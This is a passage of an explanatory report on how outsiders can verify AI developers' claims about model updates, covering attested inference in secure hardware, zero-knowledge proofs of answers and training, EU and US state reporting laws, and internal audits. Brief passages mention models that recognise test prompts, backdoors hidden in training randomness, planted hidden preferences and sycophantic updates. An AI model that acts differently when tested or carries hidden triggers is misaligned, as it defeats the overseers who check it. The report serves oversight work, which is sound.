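In the invented release note example, the auditor could keep the cyberattack requests secret even from the developer, so that nobody could train a model on them. The hash would still show that both versions received the same requests.

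The prototype ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE without a graphics processor (GPU). Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with ordinary hardware.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
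| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this ratio matches their figures for an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). By the same figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. A 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes. Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU, since an enclave only about doubles the cost of running on a processor. They expect a version on GPUs with built-in TEEs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Nvidia's H100 chip has this feature, although when they wrote, it couldn't protect a model spread over several GPUs.

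The protocol also has an optional first step, in which a TEE makes a quantized copy of the model and attests that the copy came from the original. The developer can then have the quantized copy audited and serve the full model. In that case, the developer can claim only that a compressed version of the served model was tested. The two versions can perform differently. The prototype scored 7.5 percentage points below the 16-bit model on MMLU, partly because it also had a different context size.

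Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the secure hardware. For the prototype, that is Amazon, which also owns the data centre. A developer could run the protocol on several makers' hardware and let each outsider choose which attestation to believe. But the developer would then have to send its weights to each maker's hardware, and one broken TEE would be enough to leak them.

### The release note under attestation

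Suppose the developer in the invented example logs a separate hash for each part of versions 2.0 and 2.1, has both versions audited in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and serves both from a TEE.

| Claim | What outsiders could check | What they would still have to trust or test |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: 2.0 stays as it was | Each attestation for 2.0 contains the same hashes | Anything the developer runs outside the TEE |
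| Content: the developer altered how 2.1 handles cyberattack requests | Which hashes changed, for example the classifier's but not the weights' | What the alteration was |
| Completeness: "Nothing else has changed" | All the other logged hashes match | Side effects on other answers |
| Effect: "refuses more requests" | Both versions' refusal rates on the auditor's secret prompts | Whether those prompts are a fair sample |
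| Correspondence: the tested version is the one in service | The audit and the service have the same hashes | The hardware |

Detecting a rise in refusals from 80% to 90% takes about 200 prompts per version. If each answer is 100 tokens, the prototype would generate the 40,000 tokens needed for both versions in about six hours, for $2.32. So even very slow attested hardware is fast enough for an occasional audit of a small model, though far too slow for a chat service.

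Attestation would help most with the completeness claim, because the developer could prove the narrow version of it. If only the classifier's hash has changed, the developer made no other edit to the listed parts. But if the hash of the weights has changed, outsiders can't tell whether the developer altered one weight or retrained the whole model. With a small extension to the protocol, the auditor could load both versions into the TEE, compare the weights there and publish only a summary, such as which layers differ.

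### Proving an answer without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof does the same job without a trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights W and supplies a proof with each answer y that

> y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the prompt, r is the random numbers used to choose the tokens, and F is the model's calculation. The checker needs the commitment and the proof but never sees the weights.

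The developer's software writes the calculation as a huge set of equations and encodes the intermediate values as polynomials. The checker tests the equations at random points instead of repeating the calculation. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the checker picks a point at random from q possible values, a false polynomial passes with a probability of at most d/q. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system in which q is about 2¹²⁴ for most of these choices, so a cheating developer has practically no chance of passing.

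These proofs used to be far too slow for real services. zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes more than six minutes to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In April 2026, Bicakci still called the overhead prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

In November 2026, two systems, Sable and FlashProve, handled models of that size and larger. Anthropic built FlashProve, an open-source prototype, with outside researchers and presented it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

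| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed | 388 seconds for one inference | About 110 tokens per second | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | – | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB |
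| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The only earlier proof of the same Llama 4 model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve is thousands of times faster, but its 110 tokens per second is not the speed at which it proves answers. Solberg explains that it processes windows of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, and that by default each proof covers only the single token after a window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and it would accept a reply the provider had cut short.

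Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that hosts of these models don't always serve what they advertise.

Both systems also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. Ordinary inference gives slightly different results depending on the hardware and batch size, so it has no single correct output to prove. Sable and FlashProve replace it with exact integer arithmetic. Sable's top-ranked next token differs from that of the original Qwen2.5 model at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's differs from the original's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Benchmark scores change less.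 On two newer Qwen models, Sable's version stayed within two percentage points of the original on general knowledge and school mathematics. A developer that wanted to prove a correspondence claim would have to test and serve the integer version, and switching customers to it would itself be an update.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving answers from ordinary serving software. The proofs are meant to cover the hidden system prompt and the reasoning budget without disclosing them, which would include many of the changes that developers make outside the weights. The work, by an independent researcher, is at a much earlier stage. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and parts of the privacy guarantee are unfinished.

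Software mistakes are another risk. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's main security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

### Proving a sample of the answers

An overhead of 70 times or more rules out proving every answer, but customers don't need that. Suppose a provider secretly sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. In the earlier example, a tester needed about 58,000 answers from each period to notice this from the text. If the customer can demand proofs for old answers, 29 chosen at random give a 95% chance of including one that the provider can't prove:

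> 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

If customers demanded proofs for one answer in a thousand, FlashProve would add an average of 7% to 9% to the normal amount of computation. The provider would learn which answers it had to prove only after sending them, so it couldn't cheat by recognising tests and answering only those honestly. It would also have to sign its answers so it couldn't disown one later. Cai and colleagues recommended TEEs for the same problem, in which a provider substitutes another model on only some requests.

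### Cheaper checks with a trusted copy

Checking takes much less computation if someone other than the provider has the weights. With *TOPLOC*, the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it generates an answer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Storing the activity itself would take about 1,000 times as much space for Llama 3.1 8B. The checker runs the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which is faster than generating it, and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms.

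Token-DiFR needs no fingerprint because the provider and the checker use the same seed, a number that determines all the random choices. The checker can therefore work out which token the trusted copy would have picked at each position. Suppose the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and the software outputs "Yes" whenever its random number is below that probability. The two versions then give different answers whenever the number falls between 0.85 and 0.90, which happens 5% of the time. A checker has a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference in 59 answers, though in practice it needs somewhat more because rounding will occasionally cause a difference even if nothing has changed. Without the seed, a tester needs about 700 answers from each version.

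For a closed model, the trusted copy has to be with an auditor, a regulator or a TEE. The customer can't do the check alone, although one recent system reduces what the customer needs. *Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with Meta's model but is unrelated, lets a client check the output of Llama 4 while storing only 3.3 GB of data, compared with about 400 GB for the weights. The stored data includes what the paper calls challenge projections. The standard version of this technique uses a secret random vector e. If a server claims that multiplying the weights W by an input x gives y, the client checks that

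> eᵀy = (eᵀW)x

Someone with the weights calculates eᵀW for the client once, in advance. After that, checking a layer of 4096 × 4096 weights takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The server does no extra work, whereas FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, according to a figure quoted in *Maverick*. But for a closed model, the client would have to trust whoever calculated eᵀW.

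A provider can also commit to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveal only the values along one path through the network and the weights that connect them. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, this takes the provider about 6 milliseconds and the checker about 12 on a 7-billion-parameter model. zkLLM takes more than six minutes on the same model. The lightweight method trades certainty for speed, because a single check may miss a false value elsewhere in the network. Each check also reveals some weights, so the method is a poor fit for a company that wants to keep them secret.

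### Proofs about training

All of these methods concern the finished model. A release note may also describe how the developer made it, for example by training 2.0 on examples of refused cyberattack requests. To prove that, the developer would commit to the training data D and show that

> W(2.1) = Train(W(2.0), D, settings, random seed)

Such a proof has to cover every training step, including the calculation of how each weight should change. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) review the progress so far. Practical early systems handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The later Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a small image classifier by today's standards, so proving a run of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. Related proofs for private training take around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images. Liang and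 colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step for a large language model with current techniques. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang likewise write that no technical means of verifying training exists, so rules about training depend on developers' own reports.

Liang and colleagues therefore have the developer prove the model's score on test sequences, which the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't tune the model to the test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed combining proofs of a model's outputs on a dataset into a certificate of its score. Although Liang and colleagues call their method a proof of training, it would support a claim about an update's effects and reveal nothing about how the developer trained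 the model.

It can also show that a new version scores better than an old one on the auditor's sequences, which is close to what checking the invented release note would require. However, the score measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as a refusal, and that probability can rise without the model refusing more often. The prototype took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512-token sequences, counting only the main operations.

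A TEE is probably the more practical way to prove how an update was made. Schnabl and colleagues use one to attest that a quantized model came from a particular original, and they suggest that the same step could include fine-tuning. The attestation would then link the hashes of 2.0, the training data and 2.1. Their prototype doesn't do this, and fine-tuning a leading model would take far more computing power than the prototype had. An auditor with enough hardware could instead repeat the training and compare the results, but would need the weights and the data.

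Even with a perfect proof of training, the auditor would still have to interpret the data. An auditor could read every number sequence that gave the Qwen model its preference for cats and find no mention of cats. Someone other than the developer would also have to supply the random seed, to rule out the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in the random numbers used in training.

The gap between inference and training also affects proposals to pause or slow AI development. Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a company's chips were serving approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on such methods. They could help enforce a full pause, but letting some training continue under agreed limits would require checks on the training itself, which are probably harder to build.

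### Valid proofs of misleading claims

A developer can attest honestly to software that treats some requests differently. If Anthropic had served Claude Fable 5 from a TEE with its hidden safeguard inside, the measurement would have been the same for every customer every day, and every attestation would have been valid. The same applies to a rule that gives certain accounts a weaker model. Attestation still makes such a rule easier to find, because the measured code has to contain it and an auditor can read that code. If the developer trains the rule into the weights instead, reading the code won't reveal it.

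The developer also decides what to put inside the TEE. The measurement doesn't cover a classifier that blocks requests before they reach the TEE, or a router that sends some customers to a different server, although those customers could notice that their attestations were missing or different.

Hashes are also much stricter than most customers need. When OpenAI fixed how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, an attested service would have shown a new measurement, just as it would for a malicious change. Providers update their inference software often, and customers who saw a new measurement every week would soon stop checking. An auditor would have to quickly review each new build and publish its reference value, or the system would produce mostly false alarms.

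The hardware itself is not entirely reliable. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on TEEs that use side channels, malicious interrupts and memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory. The measurement covers the firmware and the software image, so verifiers can reject a flawed version, but only after somebody has published the flaw.

These attacks are more worrying when outsiders check an update notice than when a company rents a TEE from a cloud provider. The cloud provider has little reason to attack its customer's TEE, but the developer being checked may own the machines, employ very good engineers and have months to work on the hardware in private. If the developer extracted a chip's signing key, it could sign any measurement it liked. Zero-knowledge proofs don't have this weakness, which is a good reason to keep working on them even though TEEs require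 much less computation.

### What providers offered in late 2026

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, Google's Vertex AI and OpenAI in September 2026, and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs or attested inference through its API. Google and Amazon rent out TEEs, but customers can't use them to check a model on Vertex AI or Bedrock. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had tools for evaluating models but didn't sign the results, so a customer couldn't use the results to prove to anyone else which model had earned a score.

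Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' reasoning. When a customer sends Claude's earlier thinking back to the API, Anthropic can use the signature to check that Claude wrote it. This protects the conversation from tampering, but outsiders can't use it to check which weights produced the text.

Ansari also writes that Anthropic doesn't document confidential inference (inference inside a TEE). That seems wrong, since Bicakci cites a design that Anthropic has published, and noze dates it to June 2025 and names Pattern Labs as a partner. Ansari's finding about the API can still be right, because publishing a design doesn't mean Anthropic offers it as a service. FlashProve doesn't yet change what Claude's customers can verify. Anthropic tested it on Meta's model and described the release as "intermediate progress".

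Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing service, which Ansari's review leaves out, is the closest thing to a working example. According to Bicakci, the service runs a language model inside a TEE and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. A customer can check the server's attestation against that policy. This covers most of what a continuity claim needs, though Microsoft itself decides what to approve.

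Ansari estimates that zero-knowledge proofs are roughly five to ten years from deployment. That looks pessimistic after FlashProve and Sable, at least for checking a sample of answers. Ansari thinks attested inference depends on providers' product decisions rather than on new technology. If a regulator required it within two to three years, Ansari thinks providers could comply by adapting TEEs already in use.

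## Legal duties to report updates and powers to inspect them

A developer that doesn't offer attestation may still have a legal duty to report an update, and in the European Union officials can demand access to the model itself. California's law on the most powerful models has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

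| | Update that triggers a duty | What the developer must report | What officials may inspect | Maximum cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | One that materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable | An updated risk report, to the AI Office | Documents, source code, weights and servers | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
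| California: SB 53 | A "substantially modified" frontier model | A transparency report, to the public | The act gives no power to inspect models | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois: SB 315 (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Independent auditors see unredacted documents from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

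### What the European Commission can inspect

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules.

The AI Office normally starts by requesting documents. Under the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission can request the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. For an update, that could include training records or the edit history of a system prompt.

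If the documents aren't enough, the Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code", but must state its reasons and set a deadline.

The detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let officials request a model's weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention. Officials can also request access to the servers that host the model and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while they use it. If the evaluation calls for it, they can have every level of access that the developer's employees have.

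Officials could use these powers to settle claims that outsiders can't check through an API. With access to the servers, an official could hash the weights in use and compare the result with the hash of the tested file. A match would largely confirm a correspondence claim. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that its staff can't see what the officials are testing. This wouldn't stop software that automatically recognises test prompts, but the regulation also bans technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation.

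Officials may still lack the old version of the model. The Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, requires developers to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, but doesn't require them to keep the weights. Its security rules apply until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. An official investigating a two-year-old update might therefore have documentation for both versions but not the old model itself.

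PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* dates full enforcement from August 2026 for newer models and from August 2027 for those on the market before August 2025. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### The price of misleading the Commission

Developers can be fined for giving the AI Office incomplete or misleading information, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The EU AI Act covers negligence as well as intent, so a developer can be fined for a misleading account of an update even if it believed that account.

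The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A misleading answer given in December 2026 could still lead to a fine in 2036. If the Commission closes a case because of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, it can reopen it. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious harm.

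These penalties protect the Commission from false statements better than they protect the public. A false claim in a public changelog wouldn't by itself count as misleading the AI Office, because it isn't an answer to the Commission. The developer would be at much greater risk of a penalty if it repeated the claim in documentation that the Act requires.

### When the Code of Practice requires a new report

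The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's general duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta declined. For models with systemic risk, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable, describes the tests and safeguards, and includes the system prompt. The signatory can redact only what national security law requires.

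The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities or tendencies through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report and might not see it until after the release, because the developer has five business days to share an update after signing it off internally. If the Office agrees and the developer supplies an interim report, the developer can take up to 15 business days.

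The invented release note, in which version 2.1 refuses more cyberattack requests, probably wouldn't trigger this duty, because more refusals would normally strengthen the case for the model's safety. A developer must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months if their capabilities or tendencies have changed. The AI Office might therefore learn of the change from an updated report, months after customers did.

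An updated Model Report must include a changelog, but this describes changes to the report, so officials may have to compare the old and new reports to work out how the model changed. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) also requires signatories to update their technical documentation for new versions of a model and keep the earlier documentation. An official could compare the two versions and ask about anything the release note left out.

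Each report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Five samples can show how a test works, but they are almost no help in checking a score. If the model refuses in all five, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation used for zero cases in a thousand prompts. The AI Office can request a larger sample, and would need one to check a claim about an update's effect.

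### Models that resemble an earlier one

A full assessment of every small update would be expensive, so the Code makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. If a developer can justify that label, it may skip several duties:

- the six-monthly update of the Model Report
- giving independent evaluators free access to the model after its release
- having outside evaluators test the model before its release
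- publishing a summary of the Model Report.

Some of the exemptions apply only to the risks for which the developer has made the comparison. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the comparison depends partly on similar benchmark performance. Benchmarks alone can't establish that two versions are equally safe. If both versions score 80% on a test of 100 questions, the true difference between them could still be about 11 percentage points in either direction. A larger benchmark would narrow that range but would still cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

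For everything else, the comparison relies on the developer's account of what changed. Suppose the developer says that 2.1 is 2.0 with a new cyberattack filter. If that account is complete, 2.1 is very likely at least as safe as 2.0 with respect to cyberattacks. But if the developer also fine-tuned the model to persist longer on long programming tasks, the old safety results may no longer apply. A claim of similar safety therefore depends on the developer having listed every change, and claims of completeness are the hardest kind to check.

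A developer might mistakenly conclude, in good faith, that a new model is similar to the old one. OpenAI could have reached that conclusion if it compared the two models just before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

The AI Office still receives the developer's justification and can investigate it, but independent evaluators and the public lose the access and information they would need to challenge the developer's comparison. The exception would be safer if the developer had to publish the list of changes its comparison relied on, even when it didn't have to publish the full summary.

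### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card counts as this report if it contains the required information.

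That information includes the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. Nothing on the list requires a developer to explain how the new version differs from the old one, so a report for version 2.1 could comply even if it looked almost the same as the report for version 2.0.

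The ban on false statements is also narrow. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. For cyberattacks, the definition covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that 2.1 refuses to help human hackers might therefore fall outside the act.

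Even a covered statement is lawful if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would protect many developers who misunderstood their own updates, though a prosecutor could argue that claiming an improvement without testing for it was unreasonable.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and allows only the Attorney General to sue. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, one violation in California would cost at most 0.01% of revenue, while the EU could fine the same developer up to $300 million, or 3%.

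The Attorney General would also need to discover the false statement, and the act creates no right to examine a model. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from their published reports. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but no official has a specific right to read it. The act does protect certain employees who report violations to the Attorney General. An employee who knew that a safety claim about an update was false would probably be the best source of evidence.

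New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, copies most of this. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same trigger, gaps in the report and good-faith exception. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, although legislators originally set the limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must also register with the state, and face a penalty of $1,000 a day for leaving false information uncorrected. But the registration form covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so this penalty wouldn't apply to a false release note.

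The amended act gives New York one advantage over California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use that power to require developers to describe each update.

Illinois uses the same "substantially modified" trigger, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and requires an annual audit from 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that auditors must receive all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit tests whether a developer follows its safety framework. An auditor might notice an unreported update, but the law doesn't require auditors to check every release note.

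### Which changes are substantial

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. New York takes the same approach. Outsiders can check whether a developer follows its published criteria, but the developer can choose criteria that few updates would meet.

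California does define "substantial modification" in another law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish information about their training data. Under that law, it means an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. This definition would cover many updates that a developer could leave unreported under SB 53. Because it refers to the whole system, it could also cover changes outside the weights.

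The following table applies the rules to some typical changes. Nobody has tested these readings in court.

| Change | Needs an updated report under the EU Code? | Needs a new report in California or New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that makes a model much better at designing pathogens | Yes, before release | Very probably |
| Fine-tuning that makes it refuse more | Probably only in a six-monthly update | Depends on the developer's criteria |
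| A system prompt that shortens answers | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| A new classifier that blocks more requests | Probably only in a six-monthly update | Probably not |
| Removing a classifier that the safety case relied on | Yes, before release | Unclear |

The state laws apply most clearly to fine-tuning, because it changes the model as they define it. A developer could argue that a new system prompt or classifier never modifies a "frontier model", since the definition concerns what the developer trained and how much computing power it used. The EU Code is broader. Under its glossary, versions with different tools or safeguards are versions of the same model, and the Model Report must describe them.

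The 25-word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 would fall below every threshold in these laws, because it had no obvious connection to catastrophic or systemic risk. The laws don't protect customers against ordinary declines in quality, even when the update notice is misleading.

Removing a classifier can break the state laws even if it doesn't trigger a new report. If a large developer's framework promises that a classifier will block requests for help with biological weapons, removing it would violate the framework, and that violation carries the same maximum penalty as a false statement. Before enforcing the law, an official would have to find out that the developer had removed the classifier.

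Anthropic could have complied with the Code without telling customers that the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 was designed to make some of their answers worse. A Model Report must describe every safety mitigation, so Anthropic would have had to tell the AI Office about the safeguard if it counted as one. But the published summary can omit details that would make a safeguard less effective.

Outsiders may not know whether these laws apply to a particular model, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used in training. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists this among the issues the department must consider when it recommends changes. The department is supposed to aim for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

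### Federal law and proposals

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026) described the three state laws as "essentially a national framework" in the absence of federal action. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include making false claims about an update. But its general powers don't require developers to announce updates.

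The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would have overridden some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that wording. The following month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with compulsory outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Evaluators inside a company could check an update notice against its internal records, but both plans are only proposals.

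AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey, defends transparency rules as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing a fixed list of reportable changes into law, but a weaker one against requiring developers to describe the changes they make, since that duty wouldn't become outdated as the technology changed.

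### Use of the powers so far

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation of a model under Article 92, or a fine for misleading it about an update. It had held its full powers for only four months, and it could have requested documents in private. California's law had been in force for eleven months, and the state had apparently not publicly penalized any developer for a false statement about a model update either. The absence of cases is weak evidence that developers' notices are accurate, particularly in California, where officials would have trouble detecting a false notice.

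New York is still building its oversight capacity. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). On 17 November the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers can already register, but nobody can enforce the act's duties until January.

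### How inspectors check software updates in cars

Car regulators already have a working system for checking software updates. UN Regulation No. 156 applies in the EU, Japan and many other places, though not in the United States. To get approval for a new type of vehicle, a manufacturer must show the authorities that it has reliable procedures for managing software updates. The certificate confirming this lasts up to three years.

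The regulation links software to the legal requirements it affects. UN Regulation No. 79, for example, covers steering, so the software relevant to steering has an identifier called R79SWIN. The process for an update works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer assesses whether the update affects any system that the authorities have approved.
2. If the update requires a new or extended approval, the manufacturer gets that approval before releasing it and changes the identifier.
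3. The manufacturer records the software versions before and after the update, with data such as hashes that can confirm each file's integrity.
4. An inspector reads the identifier through the car's diagnostic port and compares it with the approved one.

Manufacturers may instead declare the software versions to the authority without storing the identifiers in the car. Either way, an inspector can compare the vehicle with an official record. The manufacturer still judges first whether an update matters, as AI developers do in California, but vehicle authorities examine its procedure for doing so. They can also withhold approval, which stops the manufacturer from selling the vehicle.

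The system works partly because a car's functions are fairly separate. A manufacturer can update the radio and show that the steering software file is unchanged. An AI developer can't isolate the effects of fine-tuning in this way. Regulators also have agreed tests with pass marks for steering and brakes, but none for how often a model should refuse a borderline request.

Inspectors also have less access to a language model than to a car. They can plug a reader into a car, but a language model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can change it within minutes or serve different versions to different customers. The EU's right to inspect servers partly solves this, but an occasional visit wouldn't catch a change that the developer reversed before the visit.

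The register would be easier to adopt. A regulator could require developers to file hashes like those in a transparency log with every update, substantial or not, so that officials who later gained access could check for unreported changes. None of the four laws explicitly requires such a register, but New York's new office might be able to create one under its power to add reporting requirements.

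## Audits with access inside the company

A developer can invite auditors in without waiting for a regulator to demand access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data and methods, source code, deployment details and internal test results. The paper treats this separately from white-box access because an auditor could have a model's weights and still have none of this information.

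### The release note in the company's records

Suppose an auditor at the developer's offices wants to check the invented note, which says that version 2.1 refuses more requests for cyberattack help and that nothing else has changed.

The training logs should show which version the training started from, what data the developer used and how long the training ran. Suppose the release note mentions only training the model to refuse cyberattack requests, but the data includes 5,000 examples of such refusals and 40,000 long programming tasks. The developer did what it announced, but it also trained the model on programming without disclosing it. An auditor who only compared the weights would struggle to work that out.

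To check the serving system, the auditor can use software to list every recorded edit to the system prompt, classifiers, router and inference software between the two releases, instead of relying on the developer's own list. Reading the edits takes longer, so the auditor may read only a random sample, which is likely to reveal frequent omissions but can easily miss a single one. If the auditor reads 60 of 400 edits, the chance of seeing one particular unannounced edit is only 15%. If 20 of the edits are unannounced, the chance of seeing at least one is about 96%.

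Some edits may not be in the history. Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review process. The auditor should also compare the recorded configuration with what the servers load, which would help test the correspondence claim too.

Internal test records show how the developer arrived at a published score. Suppose both versions really refuse 85% of cyberattack requests, and the developer tests version 2.1 ten times with 200 new prompts each time. The best of the ten scores will, on average, be nearly four percentage points too high by chance alone. If the developer publishes only that score, refusals will seem to have risen, but the auditor can see all ten scores. Test notes can also contain warnings. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was slightly off, and an auditor who read their comments before launch could have asked what they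 meant.

Traffic logs give the auditor a random sample of real requests, which no outside tester has. The auditor could run the same logged requests through both versions and count refusals by subject to find out whether 2.1 turns away more questions about cooking or tax. This would be better than comparing refusals logged before and after the update, because users may also have started asking different things. The logs contain customers' private conversations, so the developer might reasonably insist on running the auditor's code itself and handing over only the totals.

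Staff interviews help the auditor understand the records and decide where to look next. An engineer might say that the extra refusals were a side effect of an attempt to fix something else. The auditor would then check that account against the training logs.

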